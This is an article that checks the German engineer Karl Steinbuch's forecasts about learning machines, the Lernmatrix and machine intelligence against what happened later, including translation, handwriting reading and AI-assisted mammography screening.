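# Karl Steinbuch's forecasts about intelligent machines and computing, checked against what happened

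## Who Steinbuch was and how his forecasts can be scored

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a German communications engineer and a professor at Karlsruhe. Around 1960 he built an early artificial neural network, the Lernmatrix, and in the following decade he became one of West Germany's best-known writers on computers. From 1959 into the 1980s he wrote and lectured about whether machines would learn, whether they would match human intelligence, how people would call up information from a distance, what work automata would take over and how computers would teach. He often looked ahead to the year 2000 or to "the coming decades". As of December 2026 those periods have passed, so his forecasts can be compared with what happened.

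### From the laboratory to the bestseller list

Steinbuch was a baker's son from Cannstatt, near Stuttgart. He studied physics and took his doctorate in 1944 while on leave from the front, according to Klaus Biener's birthday tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen (1997). In 1948 he joined Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a Stuttgart maker of telephone equipment and computers, and became head of development. Computers of the time used vacuum tubes, which often failed. The American ENIAC of 1946 had about 18,000 tubes and stood idle two-thirds of the time. Steinbuch pressed for transistors from 1954, and under him SEL finished the ER 56, a general-purpose computer that added two numbers in 0.3 milliseconds. Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen call it the first fully transistorised digital computer in Europe in *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005* (2005).

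He also developed the "Informatik-System", which automated orders and dispatch for the mail-order house Quelle. In 1957 he published an article titled "Informatik", a word he had coined with his colleague Helmut Gröttrup to mean automatic information processing. The word later became the German name for computer science.

In 1958 the technical university at Karlsruhe gave Steinbuch a chair in telecommunications. The university did not own a computer at the time, according to *Mitbegründer der Informatik* (2017), a press release for his hundredth birthday from the university's successor, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Steinbuch shifted the chair's focus from telephony to information processing. By 1960 his institute had a separate group for pattern recognition, the sorting of images, written characters or sounds into classes by machine, and by 1970 he employed 27 researchers.

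Steinbuch's own part in the research shrank as the institute grew. The historian Philipp Aumann, in the fullest study of his technical work, *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie* (2007), writes that Steinbuch gave more and more of his time to popular books, lectures, radio and television. Aumann quotes the Viennese computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek, who thought the praise and hostility that met Steinbuch's first bestseller had given him a mission. Seefried (2015), in *Zukünfte*, a history of futures research, dates this shift to the mid-1960s and adds that Steinbuch did not follow the field from analogue to digital technology, which is surprising given that he was behind the ER 56. The timing matters for judging his forecasts because he made the earliest ones as an engineer describing his own work, and most of the later ones as a public figure arguing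 for a cause.

In 1968 and 1969 that cause brought him close to the Social Democrats, and the press mentioned him as a possible minister under Willy Brandt. In the 1970s he moved to the conservative CSU, and in old age he wrote regularly for journals close to the far-right NPD.

### Cybernetics

Nearly everything Steinbuch expected of machines rests on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines using the same concepts for both. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s. Cyberneticists study what a system does with the signals it receives, regardless of what it is made of. For example, a thermostat and a warm-blooded animal both measure a temperature, compare it with a target and act on the difference, so one description covers both. Aumann stresses that researchers analysed living things as if they were communication systems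 and then tried to build circuits that behaved in the same way. Cybernetics never became a discipline of its own, and institutes with the word in their names often had little in common. For Steinbuch it was closer to a world view. If only function counts, nothing obvious stops a machine from doing what a brain does, and the remaining questions are how and when it will do so.

### Where the forecasts stand

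Six books hold most of his statements about the future:

- *Automat und Mensch* ("Machine and Man"), 1961, on human and machine intelligence, with three revised editions up to the early 1970s
- *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society"), 1966, on the history and future of communications technology
- *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed"), 1968, on the failings of West German society
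- *Programm 2000*, 1969 or 1970
- *Mensch Technik Zukunft* ("Man, Technology, Future"), 1971
- *Maßlos informiert* ("Informed Beyond Measure"), 1978

The sources disagree on two of these dates. Aumann gives 1970 for *Programm 2000* and 1971 for the last edition of *Automat und Mensch*, while Widrow and colleagues give 1969 and 1972. A difference of one year doesn't matter for a forecast three decades ahead. Shorter texts also count, including a June 1959 lecture on learning automata and "Communication in the Year 2000", his paper for an international congress on the future in Oslo in 1967.

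### Forecasts, possibilities and demands

Steinbuch's books mix statements of different kinds, often on the same page, and only some of them can turn out right or wrong.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen. For example, in the 1959 lecture Steinbuch expected learning systems to become very important in many fields "in the coming decades".

In a claim of possibility, Steinbuch asserts only that something can be done in principle. The central one is his thesis that the arrangement and interaction of an organism's parts can fully explain how it takes in, processes and stores information, including how it thinks. Such a claim has no deadline, so it is right if somebody builds a machine that does what he thought possible, and it stays open until then.

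Demands about what society ought to do cannot be scored, whether or not they are sensible. In 1968, for example, Steinbuch wrote, "Above all we need concrete, criticisable social utopias."

Steinbuch's statements are hard to sort because he slid from one kind to another. Heyder (1968), in *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, a friendly review of *Falsch programmiert*, quotes a passage in which Steinbuch finds it fairly certain that raw materials, energy sources and means of communication will have to come under social control once technology is perfected. Steinbuch calls this unavoidable in the long run and concludes that "we should" therefore work towards it. The "should" is a demand, so it is not scored. The rest is a forecast, but no year's events could refute it because it is tied to "the long run" and to a perfected technology.

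He was well aware of this distinction. Seefried shows that he at first wanted futures research to observe developments from a distance and leave it to others to proclaim goals. In 1968 he added that it should also pursue "desirable futures", a change she connects with his move toward the Social Democrats. His statements from that year therefore need the most careful sorting into forecasts and goals.

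### Questions and verdicts

Scoring each forecast requires establishing what Steinbuch said, in which text, by when he expected it, what would count as fulfilment, and what happened. In his 1959 lecture, printed in the journal *Physikalische Blätter* in 1960, he forecast that learning systems would matter greatly in many fields in "the coming decades". That forecast would be fulfilled if such systems did routine work in several unrelated fields. The definition of fulfilment is the part most open to abuse, because a judge who already knows the outcome can choose a definition to fit it. The safeguard is to use Steinbuch's own definitions wherever he gave them. By a learning automaton he meant one that changes its behaviour on the basis of its experience, so his forecast should be checked against that meaning, whatever people now associate with the term.

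The answers lead to one of four verdicts. The television film *Richtung 2000*, which is not by Steinbuch, illustrates all four. The West German broadcaster ZDF showed it in February 1972, and it follows Herr B. through an ordinary day in October 2000. *2000 Revisited* (Dobroć and Rothenhäusler, 2020) compares parts of that day with the real turn of the century, and the first two examples below follow its findings.

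| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the film |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | It happened much as described, and in time | Herr B.'s train covers 80 kilometres in 15 minutes; by 2000 commuters did use trains that reached 300 km/h |
| Borne out by another route or later than he implied | People got the service he described, but by other means or after the date | Herr B. speaks to his superior by picture telephone; that device never caught on, but video calls over the internet did in the following decade |
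| Not borne out | It had not happened by December 2026 | Herr B. will retire at 50, like others of his generation |
| Too vague to score | No event could have shown it to be wrong | The narrator warns that there is not much time left to slow the destruction of the environment |

The second verdict is easy to give too generously, because almost any forecast comes true if the judge describes it loosely enough. It therefore applies only where people can now do the particular thing Steinbuch said they would, not just something similar. If one sentence contains two forecasts, each gets its own verdict.

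### What makes the scoring difficult

Steinbuch seldom named a year, and a forecast without a deadline could always still come true. Where he gave no date, 2000 is a reasonable deadline, because he put that year in the titles of a book and of the Oslo paper, and it fits "the coming decades" as he used the phrase in 1959. Anything that came after 2000 counts as late unless he allowed more time. If he expressly left the time open, as with "the long run", and the thing has not happened, the forecast is too vague to score.

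Widrow and colleagues note that Steinbuch revised and expanded *Automat und Mensch* three times. Computing changed so much that a sentence that would have been bold in 1961 might only describe the state of the art by 1971. Each forecast therefore takes the date of the earliest edition known to contain it. If a historian quotes the book without making the edition clear, the later date applies, because it gives Steinbuch less credit for foresight.

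Tributes to Steinbuch are warm and easy to find, but they are nearly useless as a record of his accuracy. KIT credits him with foreseeing that after 2000 people would watch films and read text messages on portable minicomputers, but names neither a book nor a page. Widrow and colleagues write that *Falsch programmiert* and *Programm 2000* predicted, thirty years ahead, the economic crisis Germany was going through in 2005. The tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen traces modern copying and fax technology to the Lernmatrix. According to Aumann, SEL helped develop that circuit until it withdrew in 1961, and no other company would take it on afterwards. None of these tributes mentions a failed forecast. They can suggest where to search, but a forecast counts only if it appears in a dated text by Steinbuch or if a historian quotes or documents it from one. His "information banks", which KIT compares to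 search engines, count because Seefried documents them from his writings. KIT's tribute alone is not enough evidence to count the forecast about portable minicomputers.

Historians also select which forecasts to quote. Seefried writes about the confidence of the 1960s and its collapse, and she tends to pick passages in which Steinbuch overreached. The surviving sample of forecasts is therefore skewed in both directions, and a percentage hit rate would look more precise than it could be.

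Seefried also objects to scoring forecasts at all. She declines to ask whether the forecasts of the period came true, because publishing a forecast affects the future it describes. People may believe it and so bring it about (a self-fulfilling prophecy), or they may be alarmed by it and prevent it (a self-destroying one), in which case the forecaster looks wrong because people listened. She repeats the point in her foreword to Dobroć and Rothenhäusler's volume, whose introduction nevertheless checks the ZDF film against events.

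The objection is strong when applied to Steinbuch's campaigning. Seefried argues that he used warnings partly to win attention for the planning he wanted, as when he compared technical progress to a vehicle racing ahead without any control. *Falsch programmiert* and *Programm 2000* were on the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* for months, so politicians and officials may well have acted on them. The objection is much weaker when applied to what he wrote about machines. Most of the decisive work on chips, networks and learning programs took place in the United States, and Widrow and colleagues report that Steinbuch remained largely unknown outside Germany. His books therefore probably did not bring about the internet or delay it.

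Whether scoring is worthwhile also depends on the purpose. It is useful for judging whether Steinbuch reasoned well about technology, but it hardly matters for explaining why people in 1968 believed what they did. Steinbuch could hardly have objected to being scored, since he held that accurate forecasts were possible, especially for technology. He argued that innovations take years to develop and need large sums of money, so technology changes fairly steadily. He even defined truth as whatever regularly makes accurate forecasts possible. Ulrich (1980), in *Technikprognosen*, already compared the technological forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s with what happened, while Steinbuch was still publishing.

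Warnings do need separate treatment because of this objection. A warning is a forecast of what will happen if things go on as they are, so it can be scored only if they did. For instance, Steinbuch wrote that a society's standard of living and political influence decline if it doesn't contribute adequately to technical progress. Anyone scoring this for West Germany would first have to establish whether its contribution was adequate, but Steinbuch never said how much would have been enough.

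## Learning machines

Steinbuch's forecasts about learning machines start with "Lernende Automaten" ("Learning Automata"), a lecture he gave in Karlsruhe in June 1959. He began by complaining that the hardest part of using an automaton was writing its program. This had become routine for numerical work, but for some other tasks nobody had even a working hypothesis about how to do it. Aumann quotes his two examples, which were manipulating logical relations to find new mathematical laws and stringing words together into meaningful, grammatical text in automatic translation.

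Steinbuch proposed a machine that would find the program steps itself. It would have an internal model of the outside world, try possible actions in that model, and perform only the action that produced the desired reaction there. For example, such a heating controller would learn from past mornings how fast the building warms up. It would use its model to test turning the boiler on at five and at six, then choose whichever time gave a warm office at eight.

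Memory limited learning machines, because a model of anything complicated takes a lot of storage. Widrow and colleagues recall that Reiner Hartenstein, one of Steinbuch's first graduate students at Karlsruhe, used an ER 56 whose main memory was at first very small because every bit needed its own circuit of separate transistors. Steinbuch accepted that learning automata would for the time being work only where fairly simple models were enough. He saw storage capacity as the brain's greatest advantage over the computer, but a temporary one, because computer memories were growing fast. He therefore expected learning systems to matter greatly in many fields in the coming decades.

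Steinbuch went further in a 1962 article for the journal of the German engineers' association. He wrote that automata could improve beyond all known functions by "mutation and selection" of their programs, the method by which organisms had evolved mental abilities. An automaton would then develop ways of functioning that its designer had not thought of.

### How the Lernmatrix works

The Lernmatrix, which Steinbuch described in the new journal *Kybernetik* in 1961, was his first attempt to build a machine that learned. He told Hecht-Nielsen in the early 1990s that watching his children learn had made him want to understand how learning works. The circuit is much simpler than the automaton of the lecture. It has no model of the world and does not choose between actions. It imitates Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that hears a bell whenever food arrives comes to salivate at the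 bell alone. Similarly, the Lernmatrix receives a set of properties together with a meaning, and later produces the meaning from the properties alone.

The Lernmatrix is a grid of wires. The wires for properties run in one direction and cross the wires for meanings, with a component at each crossing that can form a connection. In the version for yes/no signals, each property has two wires, one that is live when the property is present and one that is live when it is absent.

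In the learning phase, the operator switches on the property wires and the wire for the correct meaning together. Wherever two live wires cross, a connection forms and stays. In the recall phase, the operator switches on only the property wires. Every connection on a live property wire adds current to its meaning wire, and a detector picks the meaning wire with the most current.

Suppose an image has six fields, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and the machine has learned three patterns. Someone then shows it a new pattern, 110000.

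| Meaning | Stored pattern | Places that agree with 110000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111000 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| B | 000111 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 101010 | 1, 4, 6 | 3 |

A wins, although the input differs from it in the third place. This tolerance of damaged input makes the circuit more useful than a plain look-up table. But A and C differ in only two places, so a single error can make them indistinguishable. The input 101000, for example, agrees with each of them in five places.

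The wires for absent properties matter too, because they let the machine count shared 0s. If it counted only shared 1s, a stored pattern of 111111 would match every 1 in any input, and here it would tie with A at 2. With shared 0s included, A scores 5 and 111111 scores 2.

In symbols, if w is a stored pattern and x the input, the score is the sum over all places i of

w_i x_i + (1 − w_i)(1 − x_i).

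The circuit computes this sum for all stored patterns at once, because the currents add up in the wires. Mathematically, it multiplies a matrix (the stored connections) by a vector (the input) and selects the largest entry of the result. It also runs in reverse, so switching on the wire for A produces 111000.

In the Lernmatrix, each meaning has its own wire, so learning C does no damage to A. The drawback, according to *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), is that similar patterns can never merge into a single strong representative. The Lernmatrix stores examples, but it doesn't extract what ten different handwritten As have in common.

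*30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) classes the Lernmatrix as a machine based on linear discriminant functions, meaning that it decides by comparing weighted sums. This also limits the rules it can carry out. The paper shows that a single two-input element of the Adaline, Widrow's own device from the same period, can carry out 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules. It fails on "both inputs are the same" and on the opposite rule. A Lernmatrix with one wire per class has the same limit, and removing it takes several layers.

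A learning matrix from 1969 survives at the ZKM, an art and media centre in Karlsruhe. According to ZKM's *Lernmatrix*, photocells read the five vowels in upper and lower case, and a matrix of 200 relays learns them and recognises them even when slightly misshapen. Relays are either open or closed, and graded values were much harder to store. Müller (1964), in *Eigenschaften und Aufbau von Lernmatrizen für nichtbinäre Signale*, a study from Steinbuch's faculty, named storing non-binary values at the matrix's crossings as the main problem in building such a machine. Müller found that transfluxors, magnetic components that hold a variable setting, could store these values.

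### The magic wand

Steinbuch had begun this work as an employee of SEL, and he stayed on as its paid adviser after he moved to Karlsruhe. SEL wanted exclusive patent rights and a circuit it could mass-produce. In August 1960 he wrote to one of its directors that the Lernmatrix was "a magic wand for learning processes". He admitted he could hardly name an immediate use, but he felt sure it would open up entirely new areas for communications engineering. He added that if his "very optimistic forecast" was even partly right, SEL could build up a noticeable lead over its competitors for fairly little money.

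In July 1961 Steinbuch was "convinced" that SEL's decision to work on the device would also pay off financially. A month later he asked the company to take over the whole project and set up a small laboratory for learning automata and character recognition, with no deadlines. But SEL's management had decided to cut back on long-term projects, and in November 1961 it told him that it could no longer promise effective support and that he was free to look for another industrial partner. SEL kept helping him with patents, including the one he received on the Lernmatrix in 1965, but did no more development. No other firm took up his patents when he offered them, because he still could not name an application that would justify mass production.

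Researchers outside SEL who had good reason to persist also gave up on the Lernmatrix hardware. The company's short planning horizon therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, though Aumann stresses the clash between a scientist's timescale and a company's. Research groups in Jena and Dresden, in East Germany, worked on the Lernmatrix independently of Steinbuch, without success. Helmar Frank's group in Berlin, which built teaching machines, took the Lernmatrix as a model but never used the circuit. At Steinbuch's own institute, engineers developed a self-adjusting controller for industry in 1968 and 1969. They modelled its training process on the Lernmatrix but ran both the trainer and the trainable classifier as a program on a digital computer. By about 1970 the institute had stopped trying to build the circuit for practical use, and by 1971 Steinbuch too was counting on programs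 for large general-purpose computers.

The commercial forecast did not come true. It deserves slightly less weight than his published ones, because he made it in letters seeking support and called it optimistic himself. But he repeated it more confidently a year later, even though he still had not found a use.

Zemanek wrote in 1977 that learning programs and the Lernmatrix had not delivered what "we all" had hoped, but that the Karlsruhe school's work on character recognition and adaptive systems was unthinkable without them. In a 1995 article, the electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg called Steinbuch an unjustly forgotten pioneer and considered the Lernmatrix technically usable and at least the equal of the early American networks.

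When neural networks came back into fashion in the mid-1980s, the ideas travelled only from the United States to Europe, and according to Aumann, references to Steinbuch were missing entirely. Hilberg blamed this on German computer scientists reading only English-language literature by then. Aumann adds that universities did not teach the Lernmatrix and industry did not use it. There were some references, however. Widrow and Lehr name the Lernmatrix in the first paragraph of their 1990 survey as an early development in the field. Widrow is not a typical case, since he had invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964 to compare their two designs and they became friends. Credit is easier to find now. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) calls Steinbuch's circuit the earliest work on associative memory in electronics and computer science.

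The grid itself has also come back into use. *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders* (2018) traces the crossbar array, a grid of crossing wires with a memory component at every crossing, to "Die Lernmatrix". An ordinary computer must fetch each stored number from memory before multiplying by it. In a crossbar, the current flows through the component that holds the stored value, so the grid multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step. *Convergence of energy-based learning in linear resistive networks* (2025) gives this as the reason for the crossbar's popularity in in-memory computing. Such multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. A popular component is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it. This makes it a candidate for the graded storage that Müller wanted in 1964.

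Engineers still find the layout Steinbuch chose attractive, but that does not make his 1960 forecast correct, because he promised SEL a product. Much of the current work is still mathematical. *Convergence of energy-based learning in linear resistive networks* tests its learning method on a simulated grid with 40 inputs and 30 outputs, and *Learning in Memristive Neural Networks* (2025) assumes for simplicity that all memristors in the grid are identical. In 2026 nearly all large neural networks run on digital chips.

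### What learning machines came to do

Although the device failed, Steinbuch's broader forecast that learning systems would matter greatly in many fields was borne out, because they were doing routine work in several unrelated fields before 2000. Adaptive filters meet his definition of learning, a change of behaviour through experience, because they use their errors to correct their own settings. Widrow and Lehr report major commercial uses of them in high-speed modems and in echo cancellers for long-distance telephone and satellite circuits. They also list small neural networks, with fewer than 150 elements, that had been used successfully to detect explosives at airports and mines at sea. By 1998 a network from Yann LeCun's group at AT&T was reading several million bank cheques a day.

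The wider definition of a learning system is the fair one, because Steinbuch's forecast was about learning systems in general and he expected only simple models to be practical at first. A stricter definition could be based on his 1959 lecture, which described a machine that tries out actions in an internal model before it acts. A modem does not do this. Programs that learn such a model and then plan with it became prominent much later. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned in 2019 to play chess and Go without being given a model of the rules to plan with.

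Steinbuch was right that the shortage of memory would pass. A phone with eight gigabytes of working memory holds more than 60 billion bits, whereas the ER 56 needed a separate transistor circuit for every bit. He was less right about how much depended on memory, because more of it alone would not have produced the machines he wanted. In 1990 Widrow and Lehr wrote that processing speed limited the size of networks, and they warned that enormous computing power would help little unless people learned to use it. Researchers also lacked a good way to train networks of several layers. Widrow's group tried in the 1960s, failed, and switched to signal processing. The method that eventually worked, backpropagation, passes the error at the output back through the layers to correct each connection. Paul Werbos published it in his 1974 dissertation, but almost nobody noticed, and it became widely known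 only after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams rediscovered it in the 1980s.

In the 1961 paper Steinbuch listed four uses for the Lernmatrix: recognising characters, recognising speech, decoding learned signals even when distorted, and retrieving stored information. Machines now do all of this, but none of them is a Lernmatrix, so his forecasts for character recognition, speech recognition and retrieval were borne out by another route. Researchers at a 1972 colloquium in Karlsruhe had practical methods for reading typed characters but not handwriting, which cheque readers could read in the 1990s. Dictation programs for continuous speech went on sale in 1997, only seven years after Widrow and Lehr wrote that machine speech recognition was far worse than an adult's. Web search was in wide use by 2000, though it relied mainly on word indexes and ranking formulas designed by engineers. Retrieval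 by learned similarity, which is closer to what the Lernmatrix does, became common later.

RZ-Mitteilungen credits the Lernmatrix, which Steinbuch considered his most important invention, with ultimately making character recognition and automatic translation possible. The device's history does not support this, and translation in particular developed by a different route. The free translation services on the web in the late 1990s used rules and dictionaries written by people, and their output was often barely grammatical. Fluent text came in the 2010s, when neural networks learned from very large numbers of translated sentences, and in 2026 a phone produces it in seconds. His forecast for translation therefore came true later than he implied. His 1959 diagnosis holds up better, since people never managed to write a good translation program by hand and a learning system had to find the steps.

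Mathematics took longer still, and the diagnosis was only half right there. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP manipulated logical relations and established a new mathematical law, almost exactly as Steinbuch had put it, but it followed search rules that McCune had written and did not learn. It was also a rare success, and learning systems overtook this approach only in the 2020s. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Machines that learn now find new mathematics, so this forecast came true later than Steinbuch implied, a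 quarter of a century after the deadline of 2000.

In the 1962 statement, Steinbuch forecast that automata would develop functions their designers had not thought of, and that they would do so by mutation and selection. A well-known 1996 experiment fits both forecasts. Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a chip that could tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit, which no engineer would have designed, relied on some cells with no visible connection to the rest and worked worse when he disabled them. Steinbuch was right about unforeseen functions, but evolving programs has remained a niche method. Developers train most learning systems by correcting errors step by step, and the functions that surprise designers today mostly come from that training.

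## Machine intelligence equal to or above the human

Steinbuch expected learning machines to be useful. In *Automat und Mensch*, he also argued that a machine could in principle do everything a human mind does. In 1971 he added that computers might one day be more "intelligent" than people.

### The thesis of cybernetics

Steinbuch's argument starts from the claim that the mental functions we observe are the intake, processing, storage and output of information. A computer does all four, so accepting this description already concedes much of the argument. The description leaves out what it is like to think or to feel pain, which nobody can observe from outside. Steinbuch dealt with that by asserting that every subjective experience corresponds to a state of the organism that physics can describe.

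He then claimed, without proof, that nothing beyond physics is needed to explain these functions. He wrote that the need for any further assumption seemed neither proven nor even probable, and that he believed people could analyse thinking as rationally as metabolism. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who believes in a separate mind or soul. His resulting "thesis of cybernetics" holds that an organism's parts and their interaction can in principle fully explain its life and mind.

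His main evidence was that devices already did things that people had until recently thought only living creatures, especially humans, could do. One of his favourite examples was the "autonomous Lernmatrix dipole", which Aumann describes as two or more learning matrices connected so that they adapt to their surroundings according to a given scale of values. Steinbuch concluded that people could in principle build a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system, given enough effort.

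The weakest step in Steinbuch's argument is the inference from some mental functions to all of them. Building a machine that imitates a conditioned reflex does not show that a machine can invent a proof. Size alone is also not enough, because the connections must be set correctly, which his learning automata were meant to do.

In all this, Steinbuch claimed only that such machines were possible. He also wrote that the brain's performance, reliability and efficiency were out of the engineer's reach and that he could only admire them. The two statements are compatible if he meant that matching the brain would take an effort nobody could yet make. Aumann presents this praise as a reassurance that the thesis did not belittle human beings, so it would be unfair to count it as a forecast that engineers would never catch up. The point about efficiency still holds, because a brain runs on about 20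 watts and a single high-end AI chip draws about 1,000.

Aumann does not say which edition he quotes, so it is unclear when Steinbuch first put the argument in these words. One of the quotations comes from page 258, but the first edition of *Automat und Mensch* (1961) has only 253 pages, so at least that quotation comes from a later edition. The safest date for all of the quotations is 1971, when the last edition appeared.

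The thesis is still open as of December 2026. By 1986 biologists had mapped the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* and their connections, but they still cannot predict everything the worm does from that map. AI systems show only that translating a text or writing a program requires nothing beyond physics; they do not explain how a person does it.

Nobody has built a system as complex as the nervous system either. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and, by common estimates, at least 100 trillion connections. Kimi K2, one of the largest open AI models of 2025, has about one trillion adjustable weights, each much simpler than a living connection. This gap has mattered less than one might expect, because much smaller systems can do a great deal of mental work.

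### Objections and replies

Many of Steinbuch's contemporaries objected that machines only do what people have programmed them to do. He replied in *Falsch programmiert* (1968), in a passage quoted by Heyder, that programming an automaton for highly skilled work seemed to him only superficially different from training an apprentice. He added that if intelligence had to arise without any communication with the outside world, humans would not have it either. This is a good reply to the objection as stated, though it applies better to machines that learn than to the hand-written programs of 1968.

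He also complained that people kept moving the standard. He thought that a generation earlier, anyone would have called a machine intelligent if it could solve difficult calculations and translate languages. He overrated the translation programs of his day, but he was right that the standard kept moving. Chess, for example, counted as a test of intelligence until computers became good at it.

Steinbuch blamed this resistance on what he called the *Hinterwelt* ("world behind"), a German philosophical tradition that in his view placed human beings above rational explanation. He quoted the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's remark that surgeons can save thousands of lives by operating on the bowel only because nobody especially reveres it. His account may explain why some people disliked the thesis, but it does not show that they were wrong.

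Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist, made a more serious objection, aimed at attempts in general to show that humans and machines are alike. In *Der Mythos der Denkmaschine*, the 1966 German edition of his book, he accused researchers of "discovering" what they had already assumed. Aumann finds the same circularity in Steinbuch's reasoning. An engineer builds a circuit modelled on the brain as he imagines it, sees it produce a similar effect, and concludes that the brain works like the circuit without ever checking this against a real brain.

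In his 1961 paper on the Lernmatrix, Steinbuch wrote that people strongly compress the information from their senses and expand it again on its way to the muscles. The Lernmatrix did the same, so he thought it could help explain why consciousness handles only heavily processed information. Aumann notes that Steinbuch had not studied physiology in depth and modelled mental functions as he imagined them.

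Two scientists who had known the German cybernetics of the period harshly criticised this in interviews. Friedrich L. Bauer, a mathematician and computer pioneer, said Steinbuch had always tried to understand the brain with quite inadequate models, and called the Lernmatrix "utter humbug". The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein granted that it contained a new idea, but denied that it could model memory or, especially, intelligence. He said engineers had ignored how behavioural biologists define intelligence, and that he had always opposed artificial intelligence for this reason. Both interviews took place after Steinbuch's death, which Widrow and colleagues date to 4 June 2005, so he could not respond.

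In the passage from page 258 of his book, Steinbuch wrote that brains and computers have very little in common in substance, structure or the essentials of how they function. The only similarity he saw was that both achieve things one can call "mental". Helmar Frank, his assistant at Karlsruhe, had said much the same in 1961. Their aim was to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means, not to copy organisms as exactly as possible.

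If brains and computers share only their performance, the expectation that machines will match people does not depend on the Lernmatrix being a good model of the brain, so neither Bauer's criticism nor Taube's circle undermines it. But both weaken Steinbuch's use of machines as evidence for how the human mind works. The less computers have in common with brains, the less we can learn about a brain from a working computer.

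Hassenstein's objection applies to Steinbuch's expectation because it concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Someone who reserves the word for a capacity of living animals will not accept any list of completed tasks as proof that a machine is intelligent. Steinbuch judged intelligence by performance, so it is fair to score his forecast the same way.

Researchers have since found a way out of Taube's circle. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the activity of the nerve cells better. This is independent evidence that the networks resemble the visual cortex, and Steinbuch never had such evidence for the Lernmatrix.

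### The 1971 paper and X-ray diagnosis

In 1971 Steinbuch reviewed the field in "Maschinelle Intelligenz und Zeichenerkennung" ("Machine Intelligence and Pattern Recognition"), published in *Die Naturwissenschaften*. He wrote that the hopes of the 1950s remained unfulfilled and that a certain resignation had set in as the size of the task became clearer. Aumann, who quotes the paper at length, considers even the optimist Steinbuch disillusioned by then. But Steinbuch saw no reason to think that machine intelligence would suddenly meet a difficulty it could not overcome, such as a mental function that cybernetics could not explain.

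This was a sound judgement at a time when many people were losing confidence in AI. Two years later the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British universities lost their funding for it. AI stalled more than once after 1971 but recovered each time, and no one has found a mental task that machines cannot do in principle. However, Steinbuch's judgement is again a claim about what is possible.

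Steinbuch was more specific about X-ray diagnosis. He thought that programmers could solve complicated recognition problems of this kind once they had large enough general-purpose computers. This was a bold choice, given his view of machine vision. Ten years earlier, in *Zeichenerkennung*, the chapter on pattern recognition in the first edition of *Automat und Mensch*, he had written that the inferiority of artificial systems was more obvious in vision than in any other field. He was disagreeing with a famous physicist who had said he would dismiss any optician who supplied something as imperfect as the human eye.

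The forecast would be fulfilled if a program found disease in X-ray images about as reliably as a specialist does in ordinary care. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). It sold well, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such programs and found no gain in accuracy.

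Programs that learn from large collections of images did better. In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023, an AI program and two radiologists examined mammograms from about 55,000 women. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers. The program alone would have found 246, and the program with one radiologist 261.

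MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and usually only the images with the highest scores went to two radiologists. Results published in 2025 showed that reading with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the final results, published in January 2026, matter more. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which good screening should prevent, were about 12% less common in the AI group.

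Steinbuch's forecast about X-ray diagnosis therefore came true later than he implied, roughly two decades after 2000. The strongest evidence covers only one kind of image and one disease, and radiologists still made the decisions in MASAI. But Steinbuch had said only that computers could solve such problems. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, made a much stronger claim in 2016, saying that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

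### More intelligent than people

Steinbuch wrote in the same paper that research on problem-solving by machine would be of purely theoretical interest until computers were large enough, but that it prepared people for the day when computers would be "possibly 'more intelligent'" than humans. He did not say when that would happen.

The American economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had been much less cautious. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong. In 1985 no computer could hold an open conversation or reliably read handwriting, and in 2026 robots still cannot do plenty of physical work. Steinbuch's forecast would not have misled planners as badly as Simon's, but it gave them no dates to plan by.

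Language models have learned to converse, explain and write programs mostly from text, without a body. This weakens what was long a good argument against Steinbuch's reliance on larger computers. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence needs a body and grows out of dealing with the physical world. This looked convincing around 2000. A fast computer could win at chess because the game has fixed rules, as IBM's Deep Blue did against the world champion in 1997, but language is about things in the world, and a program could print a railway timetable without any understanding of trains. Brooks's argument is now strongest for physical work.

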